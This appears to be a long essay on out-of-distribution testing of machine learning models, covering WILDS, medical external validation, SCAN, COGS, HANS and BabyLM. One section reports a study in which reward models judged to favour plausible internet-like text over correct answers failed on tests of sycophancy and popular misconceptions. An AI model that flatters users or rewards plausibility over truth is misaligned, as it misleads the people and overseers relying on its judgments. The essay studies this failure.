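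The satellite benchmark tests a model on images taken later than its training data. The model sorts buildings and land into 62 categories. It is trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards, which can look different because of new construction and other changes on the ground. Images from the years between are used to choose settings. The model's official score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it is least accurate. The differences in accuracy between regions appeared only when the researchers tested on later years, so checking the model on images from the training period would not have revealed that it would soon be much less accurate on some continents than on others.

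WILDS shows that serious failures occur in realistic conditions, but it can't be used to estimate how often they occur, since Koh and colleagues chose their datasets because scores dropped on them. They also tried shifts in time and product category among Amazon reviews, and in time and user among Yelp reviews, found mostly modest drops, and left these shifts out.

They also required every dataset to offer what they call leverage, meaning information in the training data that could help a learner cope with the shift, because, they wrote, models "cannot be expected to generalize to arbitrary distribution shifts". For example, a learner that sees slides from several hospitals has a chance to notice that staining varies between hospitals while the features that identify a tumour stay the same. The best-known benchmark on the practical side of this dispute therefore accepts part of the objection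 from learnability, although its designers argue for leverage case by case and don't prove that it is enough.

The designers of the wildlife data divided the cameras between training and test at random. The test photographs are out-of-distribution because they come from new cameras, but the split is an ordinary random one at the level of cameras. A learner with more than 200 training cameras has seen many examples of what a change of camera does, and the test measures how well it handles another change of the same sort. The tumour benchmark has about 456,000 squares but only five hospitals, so a learner sees far fewer examples of how data differ between hospitals. It also has only one test hospital, so it gives a poor estimate of how the model would do at hospitals in general.

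Koh and colleagues tried three training methods available in 2020 that use information about which hospital, camera or user each example came from, and these mostly failed. On tumours, the best of them scored 68.4 percent, slightly below ordinary training. The one clear success was in detecting toxic comments, where a method that concentrates on the group with the worst results raised accuracy for that group from 56 to 70 percent. The failures could mean that the methods were poor or that the training data didn't contain enough information, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

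### Medical models away from home

In medicine, an OOD test that reflects practice is called external validation, and it tests a model on patients from outside the data used to develop it. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, distinguishes temporal validation, on later patients at the same centre, from geographical validation, on patients elsewhere, and treats geographical validation as more demanding. Internal validation uses held-out patients from the original data. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, it cannot show whether a model will do equally well at other hospitals or in later years, because scanners, laboratory tests, record systems and the frequency of disease all vary.

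The drop in performance varies a great deal. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review of six studies, found that the models in all six did worse on outside patients. In one of the studies, Harper and colleagues tested a neural network on older patients with injuries. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it caught, barely changed (85 percent against 86). Reporting only sensitivity would have hidden a large drop in specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly cleared, which fell from 94 percent to 70. Among a hundred people without the condition, the network would have raised about thirty false alarms instead of six.

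In another study, the AUC of a model that classified prostate scans fell only from 0.95 to 0.91. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. In a third, accuracy fell from 92.3 to 91.1 percent across hospitals. Both projects used data from several medical centres, and the reviewers suggest that good training data from many centres can limit the loss. Six studies are too few to establish this, but their suggestion fits the argument from leverage.

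Large drops in performance can happen when a model relies on patterns specific to where its training data came from. *Toward universal representations of the living* describes models for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on traces left by particular brands of machine. It also describes a hypothetical warning system that predicts which patients are about to get worse. The system does very well at the hospital that developed it, partly by using patterns in which laboratory tests the staff order and how often they monitor a patient. These patterns can be informative, because worried doctors order more tests, but they reflect what the staff already suspect and may mean something else at a hospital with different routines.

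In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo recalls a 2019 study of models that look for collapsed lungs. Many of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after diagnosis. Because the test set was full of treated patients, a model that looks for the tube can score well and still miss the untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis.

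Most developers don't run the tests that would expose such problems. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviews 169 studies of AI for kidney disease. Seventeen tested their models in another region or institution, four used an independent outside group or dataset, and twelve held back part of their own data. In the remaining 136, the reviewers could not clearly identify any independent test. None of the 169 separately tested its model on later patients, so a hospital can't learn from these studies how long a model will stay accurate.

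Passing one external test doesn't justify using a model everywhere. Testing at a second hospital can reveal that a model depends on the first hospital's practices, but a third may have practices that neither shares. According to *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of AI for heart ultrasound, researchers increasingly call for a test at each clinic before use, followed by regular checks for as long as the clinic uses the model.

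A lower score on outside data also needs an explanation before anyone acts on it. *Beyond AUC* calls such a drop "not necessarily a failure" and advises researchers to compare the two groups of patients, how each hospital took its measurements and how it defined the outcome. Harper and colleagues' network may well suit a hospital that sees few elderly patients. The outside test is useful to that hospital mainly because it shows which patients the false alarms affect.

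### Behaviour learned on easy cases

A similar argument has become important in AI safety, where it concerns honesty and obedience to instructions. Developers train language models on examples that people can judge, then rely on the resulting behaviour where people can't easily judge it, such as in a long technical argument that no one has time to check. A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* uses "optimism about generalization" to describe the hope that feedback on easier decisions will carry over to important ones for which nobody can train a model directly. The commenter is sceptical of this hope and finds it more promising that people may rarely or never face decisions that humans always get wrong, in which case nobody would have to hand such decisions to a model.

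One experiment tested this hope across 69 shifts. The researchers used reward models, which help train other models by scoring their responses. They fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, an open language model from 2023, to pick the better of two responses to an instruction. If the instruction is to name Saturn's largest moon, for example, the reward model should pick "Titan" over "Europa". The researchers then tested the reward models on other kinds of instruction.

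The researchers had to account for models that lacked the knowledge a test required. If a reward model trained on English does badly in Spanish, it may not know Spanish. So they also fine-tuned a model directly on each new kind of data to see how much it could get right. They then measured what share of this the original reward model achieved, and called that share elicitation. Like the second wheat model in WILDS, this control tries to remove the part of a failure that would have occurred anyway.

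Some of the shifts were very large, going from English to Spanish, from arithmetic to university mathematics, or from ordinary programming problems to problems in invented variants of Python. The 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA did well on these, with an average elicitation of 85 percent. On other shifts, designed to expose particular mistakes such as flattering the user or sharing common human biases, its average was 53 percent, about the same as guessing. Reward models trained on everyday requests, such as writing a healthy grocery list, did poorly on questions about popular misconceptions.

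The researchers concluded that the models had learned to favour responses that resemble text from the internet, rather than to judge whether a response follows the instruction. For most instructions the two rules give the same result, since a correct answer to a question about Saturn is also something people are likely to have written. The results differ when many people believe something false. A larger model did better on the very large distribution shifts but not on the ones designed to expose mistakes.

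Making test data as different as possible from the training data doesn't guarantee an informative test. A shift is informative if the right rule and the wrong rule give different answers under it. A Spanish translation looks nothing like the English training data, but a rule that favours plausible text and a rule that favours correct answers will mostly accept the same Spanish responses. A question about a misconception can separate the two rules even if it is in plain English.

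LLaMA is old, so we can infer little about current systems from these percentages, but the structure of the problem does not depend on the model. If all the training examples fit two rules, someone who intends to rely on one of them needs a test on which the two give different answers. Geiger and colleagues could object that the training data left the choice between the rules open, but a developer planning to let the reward model judge honesty would still want to know about the 53 percent.

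Generalisation is harder to test for values than for facts. *Value generalisation 2 the missing hole in AIs abilities* argues that evidence from the world can correct a mistaken belief about facts, but no comparable measurement shows what people would want in a situation nobody has faced. A hospital can eventually find out which of its patients had tumours, but for the decisions that most worry safety researchers, there may be no later answer to compare with. Researchers therefore have to rely on tests that use shifts people can still judge, and whether the results carry over to those decisions is itself a question about generalisation.

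### Can the deployer avoid the shift?

The argument from practice assumes that the model is used on new data without being prepared for it. A sensible deployer could prepare the model first, so critics can fairly object that an OOD score for an unprepared model measures the performance of a product that such a deployer wouldn't use.

The simplest option is to collect data from the new setting and train on them. Tamang and colleagues classify the available methods by the data they need. Transfer learning uses labelled examples from the new setting, domain adaptation needs only unlabelled ones, and domain generalisation uses neither. Most WILDS tests measure domain generalisation. If a hospital's pathologists can label a few thousand squares of tissue, the score of 70.3 percent may greatly underestimate how well the adapted model would perform there. The hospital should test the adapted model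 on patients whose data were not used to adapt it.

But some deployers can't adapt in this way, because the lack of labels is their reason for using a model. In one WILDS benchmark, models estimate household wealth from satellite images. Poverty surveys are expensive and scarce in many countries, so researchers want to train a model where surveys exist and use it where they don't. In new countries, the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth was 0.45, against 0.60 for a model whose training data included those countries. (Both figures are for urban or rural areas, whichever was worse.) Adapting the model to close this gap would require the surveys it was meant to replace. Unlabelled images are plentiful, but as the reweighting example showed, a method that relies on them can also make predictions worse.

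A hospital could also monitor incoming scans for any that look unusual, but Tamang and colleagues note that there is no established best practice for detecting shifts in data as complex as images. Such monitoring would also miss any change in the right answers that leaves the inputs looking the same, as in the newsletter example. Checking the model against confirmed diagnoses would catch both kinds of shift, but only after patients have received wrong results, so it works best as a complement to testing before use.

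The model could also decline to answer. *Value generalisation 2* makes a good case that a system that detects unfamiliar inputs and then stops or calls in a human is useful, even if it can do nothing cleverer. An OOD test that requires an answer to every item gives no credit for this. Suppose a detector examines 100 slides from a new hospital, refers 40 to a pathologist, and gets 57 of the other 60 right. If a benchmark counted every referral as an error, the detector would score 57 percent. The hospital would have three mistakes and 40 slides for a pathologist to read as usual, which it might find acceptable.

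This is a sound objection to how many OOD tests are scored, but it makes the tests themselves more necessary. One can find out whether a model recognises unfamiliar slides only by showing it unfamiliar slides, and the same goes for adaptation and monitoring. A deployer who plans to depend on any of these measures should test the model with that measure in place, on data that contains the shift.

### Unfair to the method, fair to the product

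In the remaining case, no precaution would have helped, and no learning algorithm could have guaranteed better results. Suppose the hospital warning system had been trained on records from a single hospital, where doctors order a certain blood test only when they are worried about a patient. Every rule that uses the order as a warning sign fits those records, and nothing in them indicates that the habit is local. At a second hospital, staff order the same test for everyone each morning, so the system raises alarms about stable patients.

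A test at the second hospital is nevertheless a sound basis for that hospital's decision. Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions for a reliable test score do not require the training data to come from the same source as the test data. If the second hospital tests the system on a large random sample of its own recent patients, and its patients and routines stay the same, the score reliably estimates how the system will perform there. The test is out-of-distribution relative to the training data, but its sample represents the patients on whom the hospital would use the system. The hospital needs this estimate even if the training data left the right answer open, because a false alarm can harm a patient either way.

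A test that is a fair check on a product can still be an unfair way to compare learning algorithms, because the objection from learnability applies again. A researcher could train two algorithms on the first hospital's records and compare them at the second. If one happened to ignore the blood test, it would win, but that would be little evidence that it makes better use of its data.

However, the argument from practice supports only tests on the shifts that users will actually meet. A company whose programmers write only Python does not need a model's score on Java, and a clinic that sends its slides to the laboratory that stained the training slides can disregard much of the tumour result. An artificial test of logic, such as the experiment on De Morgan's laws, needs a different justification unless somebody plans to rely on the model for that kind of logic.

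A model can also do poorly in a new setting for reasons other than the shift. Koh and colleagues trained models on records of New Yorkers whom the police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, to predict who actually had one. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations, and the differences did not shrink when the researchers trained models on just the groups and places with the worst results. They suspect that the records are noisier for some groups, perhaps because of biased policing, and they oppose any use of such models. The low scores count fully against deploying the models, but treating them as a failure to generalise would lead people to change the learning algorithm when the problem is probably in the records.

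## The reply from learning: the test shows what a learner assumes

An artificial test can be useful even if nobody plans to rely on a model for anything like it. Suppose someone points to a blue triangle and calls it a "blick". The word could mean a triangle or a blue thing, and the example fits both. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, use this case to explain inductive bias. To find out which meaning a learner prefers, an experimenter can show it a red triangle and a blue square and ask which is the blick. If someone had already told the learner that red triangles are blicks, its answer would show only that it remembered.

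The question is unfair by Geiger and colleagues' definition, because the training data don't determine the answer. The reply from learning is that the experiment must leave the answer open, because two learners that both reproduce their training data perfectly can differ only on other inputs. Someone who wants to compare the learners, and not the data they received, should therefore look at cases that the data don't settle.

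### Two rules for asking a question

The clearest experiments of this kind use English questions. "My walrus can giggle" becomes "Can my walrus giggle?" A learner could produce this question by moving the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "can" or "will") to the front, or by moving the main verb's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "my walrus that will eat can giggle". The main-verb rule gives "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?", and the first-auxiliary rule gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?", which no English speaker would say. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hardly ever hear sentences that distinguish these rules, yet all of them learn the main-verb rule. He concluded that people are born with a preference for rules about sentence structure over rules about word order. Other linguists dispute that such sentences are so rare.

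McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, put neural networks in the same position. They generated 120,000 training sentences from a vocabulary of 66 words, and the networks learned either to repeat a sentence or to turn it into a question. In training, the networks had to repeat sentences like the one about the hungry walrus but never saw them turned into questions. Without the repetition, they could reasonably have concluded that English doesn't allow such sentences. This deals with part of the problem raised by "asleep", although a very cautious learner might still infer that these sentences have no question form.

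The researchers trained 1,200 networks, 100 from different random starting points for each combination of six designs and two versions of the language. Even the best design got only about 13 percent of the withheld questions exactly right, so they scored the first word, which is enough to show which rule a network had learned. One of the six designs strongly favoured the main auxiliary. All six chose it more often in the version of the language where auxiliaries agree with their subjects ("the walrus does", "the walruses do"), which provides extra evidence that structure matters.

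A preference on one task might have little to do with structure, so the 2020 experiments added another task. The network had to put a sentence such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The verb becomes "swims" if it agrees with its subject and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun, and the training data again fitted both rules. The table shows how often some types of network followed the structural rule (the median of 100 networks in each case). SRNs, GRUs and LSTMs process a sentence word by word. Attention lets a network refer back to earlier words while it produces its answer.

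| Network | Questions: moves the main auxiliary (%) | Tense: verb agrees with its subject (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2 | 4 |
| GRU | 1 | 4 |
| GRU, attention by position | 78 | 0 |
| SRN, attention by content | 64 | 0 |
| ON-LSTM, designed to form trees by itself | 5 | 5 |
| Tree-shaped network with correct parses | 99 | 94 |

The question results alone would suggest that the GRU with attention had some grasp of sentence structure, but on the other task it followed the nearest noun. The ON-LSTM did not favour structure, although its designers meant it to. Small technical details mattered too. Limiting the range of values that an LSTM with attention could store raised its score on questions from 5 to 43 percent.

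The plain GRU's low scores on the ambiguous data reflect a preference rather than an inability to represent the structural rule. McCoy and colleagues showed this by retraining the plain GRU and the tree-shaped network on data that supported only one of the two rules. Both networks learned whichever rule the data supported, with at least 91 percent accuracy. The researchers helped produce the tree-shaped network's preference by giving it the correct grammatical structure of every sentence. With trees of the wrong shape, it scored 5 and 7 percent.

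Results also differed between networks of identical design. The SRNs in the table scored from 17 to 90 percent on questions, depending only on their random starting weights and the order of the examples. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeated the question task with transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. With 80 runs for each setting, the results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average. A design's inductive bias is thus better described by how often networks of that design learn each rule than by a single training run, which can badly mislead.

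These sentences about newts and yaks are very unlike ordinary text. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) applies the method to text closer to it, from Wikipedia in English, German, Russian and Japanese. For each language, the researchers remove every sentence they identify as favouring the structural rule, then build a second corpus of the same size that includes such sentences. They train one model on each corpus, so any difference in how the models generalise must come from those sentences.

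### When shared words mislead

The same reasoning applies to models trained on real data, though that data is rarely perfectly ambiguous. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that inference models answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this habit gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" but the wrong one when it is "The actor was paid by the judge". They also considered two narrower versions of the habit. A model might accept any unbroken run of words from the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced") or any complete clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept").

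In the MultiNLI training set, 2,158 examples support the word-overlap rule and 261 contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could account for them with another shortcut. As with the word "not", the exceptions are rare, making up less than 0.1% of the training set.

The researchers built a test set called HANS from thirty sentence templates, with 1,000 examples of each. The shortcut gives the right answer in only half of the templates. They tested four models that had scored between 67 and 84 percent on the ordinary MultiNLI test. All four were nearly always right where the shortcut works. Where it fails, most scores were below 10 percent. Guessing would have given about 50, so scores this low show that the models were consistently following something like the shortcut.

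HANS also shows differences between learners. SPINN, a model that receives the grammatical structure of each sentence, did better on the cases testing the two narrower habits than two other models trained on the same examples. BERT, which had been trained on far more text than any of them, still got 0 percent on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Linzen contrasts this with people, who would probably assume from the start that any language task calls for grammar, and would find it hard to ignore grammar if asked to.

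"Right for the Wrong Reasons", the paper that introduced HANS, considers whether its test items are fair. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model that had met "believe" only in sentences like "I believed the man" could hardly have learned this. The paper calls such an item "arguably unfair", so HANS uses only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the training set in each relevant construction. The training set may still leave open which inference rule the model should adopt, but it does show how the verbs work.

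### "Jump twice"

Other tests concern compositionality, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who learns the made-up verb "to dax" immediately knows what "dax twice" means. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned this observation into a benchmark called SCAN, in which a network translates commands into actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, four times over. Thirteen words generate 20,910 commands, and Lake and Baroni divided these between training and test in several ways:

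| Commands held out for the test | Best average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8 |
| All that need 24 or more actions | 20.8 |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3 |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2 |

In the last case, the training data contain many examples of "jump" by itself and every combination of "walk", "run" and "look". The table-filling learner of Geiger and colleagues would fail this test because its entry for "twice" applied to JUMP is blank. A person passes by treating the action as a variable, so that "x twice" means doing x two times. Lake and Baroni argue that the training data "provide enough evidence to learn composition rules" of this kind and that the networks cannot extract them.

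"Turn left" was easier because the same action also occurs in commands like "walk left", so it appeared in many contexts during training. Even so, one network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person who could follow the first command but not the second, so a score of 90 percent is weak evidence that the network had learned the rule.

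Lake and Baroni concede that the "jump" test may be too opaque, since a network has little basis for treating jumping as the same sort of action as walking. When they added eight different combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose only to 38 percent, and it took 32 to reach 88 percent. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), they later joined a follow-up that criticised the original findings, but the networks still didn't learn compositionally when tested on new splits that required them to rearrange familiar words.

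Kim and Linzen (2020) designed *COGS* to be closer to natural language. It has 24,155 training examples and 21 kinds of gap between training and test. Eighteen are lexical, meaning that a known word appears in a known structure where it did not appear in training. For example, "hedgehog" is only a subject in training, where a hedgehog eats a cake, but is an object in the test, where a baby likes the hedgehog. The remaining three gaps are structural. In one, the training data include "Noah ate the cake on the plate" but no sentence that starts with a phrase like "the cake on the plate", so "The cake on the table burned" has a new structure. The other two involve deeper nesting than any in training.

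Transformers and LSTMs scored between 96 and 99 percent on ordinary test items but averaged only 16 to 35 percent on the gaps. Nearly all their successes were lexical, and they scored at or near zero on the structural gaps. The distinction matters for later results because a model that filled every lexical gap and no structural one would score 86 percent overall. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical part as learning to fill fixed templates, a much weaker achievement than building sentences with a new structure.

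### What the usual leaderboards reward

Linzen argues that standard evaluation steers researchers away from learners with useful biases. He calls it Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed (PAID) evaluation because it sets no limit on pretraining and draws the test from the same source as the fine-tuning data.

Linzen's complaint about pretraining is that the scores ignore how much text a model needed. A design that learns well from 50 million words will therefore lose to one that needs billions. One research team recorded the child of an MIT professor between the ages of 9 and 24 months and counted about eight million words that the child heard or spoke. Children in poorer Western families hear about three million words a year. The Tsimane of Bolivia spend about one fifteenth as much time per hour talking to their children as highly educated American families do. Linzen estimates that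 a person meets fewer than 100 million words before adulthood. By his figures, BERT was trained on at least 33 times as many words and T5 on at least 1,300 times as many.

The other complaint is that testing on the fine-tuning distribution rewards shortcuts, such as relying on the word "not". Linzen grants that models that do well under PAID have considerable value in applications, but he is concerned with building systems that learn language as efficiently as people and generalise as people do.

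One objection is that counting words is misleading because children also see and touch the world. Linzen doubts that any plausible amount of other experience could make up the difference between a child's 50 million words and a model's 130 billion, but he wants researchers to test this by training models on images and text together.

His main proposals are these:

- Experts should write "normative" tests, controlled sets of examples that describe how an agent ought to perform the task. An adversarial test, by contrast, looks for the weaknesses of one particular model.
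- Benchmarks should be test-only. A model needs some instruction in what the task is, but it should get this from a separate dataset, so that it can't learn the quirks of the benchmark.
- Models should share a standard pretraining corpus, with separate rankings for smaller portions of it, including some below 100 million words.

The BabyLM challenge, which Linzen helps to organise, puts much of this into practice. Entrants train a language model on text of their own choice, up to a limit of 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models. In the 100-million-word track, no new entry beat the previous year's winning design, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. On an average of language tasks and measures of human likeness, the baseline's best version scored 43.5 and the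 best new entry 39.0. In the smaller track, the best new entry beat the baseline by 42.3 to 37.4. Many teams tried to arrange the training text in a helpful order, but the most effective entries changed the architecture or the training objective.

One of the tests, BLiMP, comes close to what Linzen asked for. It consists of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checks without any fine-tuning whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Some of the small models roughly matched a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on this test, so 100 million words can be enough to learn a good deal of English grammar. The organisers also kept several tasks that require fine-tuning, because models trained on so little text can't reliably pick up a new task from a prompt. Linzen's wish for small corpora therefore conflicts with his wish for models that need hardly any instruction.

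The contest has not yet settled the question about images. Only one model entered its 2025 track for text and pictures, and it did worse than both baselines. The organisers think the image data they supplied may have held entrants back. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese in the 2026 round, in line with another of Linzen's requests. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best BLiMP score in any of these languages by early May was 80.75 percent, for English.

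### Teaching a learner what to assume

A learner's biases can come from experience as well as from its architecture. Linzen suggests that people owe theirs partly to innate building blocks and partly to experience with many different learning problems. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave an ordinary transformer this sort of experience by training it on a long series of small tasks, each with its own invented language. The network saw a few commands with their meanings, then had to interpret new commands in the same language. Word meanings changed from task to task, so memorising them did not help, and the network had to learn to work out a language from a few examples.

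Lake and Baroni gave 25 people a similar task, with 14 examples to study and 10 new commands to interpret. People gave the answer that follows from the rules 81 percent of the time. The best network did so 82 percent of the time when the researchers sampled its answers at random, and every time when they took its most probable answer. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as treating every word as the name of one symbol. The researchers had mixed such mistakes into its training at about the human rate, so some similarity was to be expected.

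Lake and Baroni used a related form of training on SCAN and COGS. They created many versions of each benchmark's training data in which the words had swapped meanings. A network that has practised on these versions has in effect learned that any verb can take the place of any other, so the single example of "jump" is enough. The error rate fell below 1 percent on the lexical parts of both benchmarks, including the "jump" test, which supports the view that the earlier failures came from what the networks assumed. The method did not address new sentence structures.

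Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, doubt that the network became systematic. If one ignores which word carries which label, 179 of the 200 validation tasks use a combination of rules that also appears in the 100,000 training tasks. On one task the network answered only 41 percent correctly and repeatedly confused a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice". Lake and Baroni report that their best network also inferred rules absent from its training, so the criticism doesn't explain everything, but it suggests that the learned bias is narrower than a general ability to combine parts.

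More recent work looks for other ways to create such biases. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) finds that transformers learn natural language faster and generalise better if they are first trained on artificial languages made of nested brackets, but do worse if they are first trained on one that only involves copying. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) extends Lake and Baroni's training method to abstract spatial puzzles. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) asks whether biases about the meanings of words can arise from ordinary pretraining alone. An OOD test of a model with a long training history therefore measures the combined effect of the model's design and everything it has learned before.

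### What makes one answer correct?

An experimenter who only wants to describe a bias doesn't need to decide which answer is correct. McCoy and colleagues could report that a network moved the first auxiliary without calling this a mistake. But a benchmark scores answers, so its designer needs a reason to prefer one way of generalising from the data over another.

The designer could appeal to what people do. This works well for natural language, because speakers determine what counts as correct English. "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?" is wrong even if the inference behind it was reasonable. The appeal is weaker for invented languages. When Lake and Baroni asked 29 people to guess the meanings of unknown commands without any examples, 17 gave the most common pattern of answers and 12 did not. BabyLM handles such disagreement sensibly. For the past tense of the made-up verb "veed", it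 compares the probabilities a model gives to "ved", "veeded" and "vode" with human participants' preferences, so no single form has to be correct.

People also have limits that a designer may not want to copy. COGS nests clauses up to twelve deep, but the evidence that people can follow such sentences covers only three to five levels. The networks failed at three to five levels too. As the questions about popular misconceptions showed, a model that answers as most people do can get the facts wrong. Human agreement on an answer doesn't prove that the training data were sufficient, because children learn from tone of voice and what they see as well as from words.

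Defining the correct continuation as the simplest rule that fits does not give a neutral standard. "Triangle" and "blue" are equally simple, and in other cases the simplest rule depends on how the learner represents the data. "Move the first auxiliary" is a short instruction for a learner that treats a sentence as a string of words, while "move the main auxiliary" is short only for one that already treats it as a tree. Choosing a representation therefore introduces the bias that the test was meant to measure. A defender of simplicity can reply that the simplest description should cover the whole language. English uses the same kinds of phrase in many positions, and a grammar based on structure describes this more briefly. This is a better argument for the main-verb rule, but it doesn't make simplicity reliable, because words like "asleep" and "donate" break simple patterns. English speakers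 say "give the museum a book" but not "donate the museum a book". Kim and Linzen deliberately left such verbs out of COGS.

That leaves the designer's intention, which is at least definite. Linzen's normative tests rely on it by having experts write down how an agent ought to behave. But the learner can't see the intention, and designers don't always notice when they have left it unclear. Woydt and colleagues found commands of the form "A before B twice" in Lake and Baroni's tasks. The grammar allows either B or the whole phrase to be repeated, and the marking scheme accepts only the first reading, although one of the study examples hints at it. In SCAN, "jump" combines with other words exactly as "walk" does because Lake and Baroni decided that it should, and the training data could have been the same if they had made "jump" an exception.

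In the question experiments, English speakers and the designers agree on the main-verb rule, so there is little doubt about which answer is correct. But a high score shows only that a learner's bias suits English. In an invented language that moved the first auxiliary, the tree-shaped network would come last and the plain GRU close to first, just as the learner that was right about every even number in world A was wrong about all of them in world B. A designer who wants to rank learners should say which family of tasks the ranking is for.

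It also helps to report which rule a model followed, not only how often it was right. In the 2018 experiments, SRNs often began a question with an auxiliary that wasn't in the sentence, while most LSTMs almost always moved the first auxiliary. Both did poorly when judged by the main-verb rule, but only the LSTMs had learned a different rule.

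## Whether a failure lies in the data or in the model

BERT judged that "The doctor saw the lawyer" entails "The lawyer saw the doctor". Perhaps it couldn't use word order, or perhaps its training data never showed that word order matters for this task. The score fits both explanations. Geiger and colleagues want designers to rule out a gap in the data before they blame a model, while Lake and Baroni hold that the SCAN training data were sufficient and the networks failed anyway. To help decide between the two explanations, researchers can add a few examples of what was missing, train the model a little more, and test it again. The data are the more likely cause if the failure disappears, and the model is if it persists.

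### A small dose of the missing examples

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, made this into a general procedure. They begin with a model trained on an ordinary dataset and a challenge set on which it does much worse. They train the model further on a small part of the challenge set, then test it on the rest of that set and on the ordinary test. (In the metaphor, the model is the patient and the challenge examples are the pathogen.) They distinguish three outcomes:

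- The gap closes and the ordinary score holds up. The original data lacked variety, and the challenge set exploited that.
- Neither score changes. The model has a weakness that a little exposure can't fix.
- The ordinary score falls, whatever happens on the challenge set. The two datasets somehow conflict, for example because one contains clues that the other lacks.

They tried the procedure on five challenge sets for natural language inference and one for reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a paragraph:

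| Challenge set | What makes it hard | Result of further training |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" at the end of the hypothesis | Gap nearly closes, ordinary score holds |
| Negation | "and false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis | Gap nearly closes, ordinary score holds |
| Spelling errors | A misspelled word | Little change |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times at the end of the premise | Little change |
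| Numerical reasoning | Quantities to compare | Gap closes, ordinary score falls |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the paragraph | About 60 percent of the gap closes, ordinary score falls |

One of the two inference models closed more than 90 percent of the gap on word overlap and negation with only 100 examples, less than 0.03 percent of the size of the MultiNLI training set. The gap on spelling errors was harder to close. Even a version of the model that processed words letter by letter barely improved, so unfamiliar words were not the only cause.

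The numerical result looks too good, since a model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 sentences. Liu and colleagues found a shortcut in the challenge set. About 35 percent of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and the right answer to 95 percent of those is "neutral". Three rules of this kind are enough to score over 80 percent. The model had probably learned the quirks of the challenge set, which would also explain why its score on the ordinary test fell. In the reading test, the misleading sentence always came last, so a model could improve by ignoring the last sentence of every paragraph. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for reasoning about tables, where a few hundred altered examples improved a model's scores on altered items and lowered them on the original tests.

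The successes deserve some of the same suspicion. Every hypothesis in the negation set ends with the same five words. A model could learn to ignore that phrase and still take "nobody" or "never" as a sign of contradiction. Its score on ordinary data wouldn't reveal this, because ignoring a phrase that hardly ever occurs there wouldn't lower the score.

### Learning a phenomenon or learning a dataset

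Making the added examples differ from the test in a controlled way can show what a model has learned from them. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) did this in *Diversify Your Datasets* with a version of BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI, using two kinds of inference. One concerns verbs that allow two word orders, as in "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". The other concerns numbers. For example, "My marriage, despite much frustration, lasted more than 7 years" entails that it lasted more than 2 years, contradicts that it lasted less than 5, and leaves open whether it lasted 8.

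The researchers turned sentences from MultiNLI into templates and asked crowdworkers for phrases to fill them. They could then change the words and keep the grammar, or change the grammar and keep the type of inference.

BERT started at 51 percent on the verb set, which had two possible answers, and at 40 percent on the number set, which had three. After 4,000 added examples, it got about 90 percent of the contradictions in the verb set right, up from almost none. It needed at least 10,000 examples for the number set, and its score there was nearly perfect with 100,000. By the original procedure, both results suggest a gap in MultiNLI, although BERT's ordinary score also fell, by about 2 points for the verbs and up to 6.5 for the numbers.

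The controlled tests changed the conclusion about numbers. After training on numbers from 30 to 49, BERT did well on new sentences with numbers in that range. On numbers from 60 to 79, or from 200 to 299, its accuracy stayed below 70 percent even after 20,000 training examples, and adding more had stopped helping. Rozen and colleagues suspect that it had mostly memorised how particular pairs of numbers compare. BERT could apply what it learned from one verb to others in sentences of the same form, but training on simple sentences prepared it less well for complicated ones.

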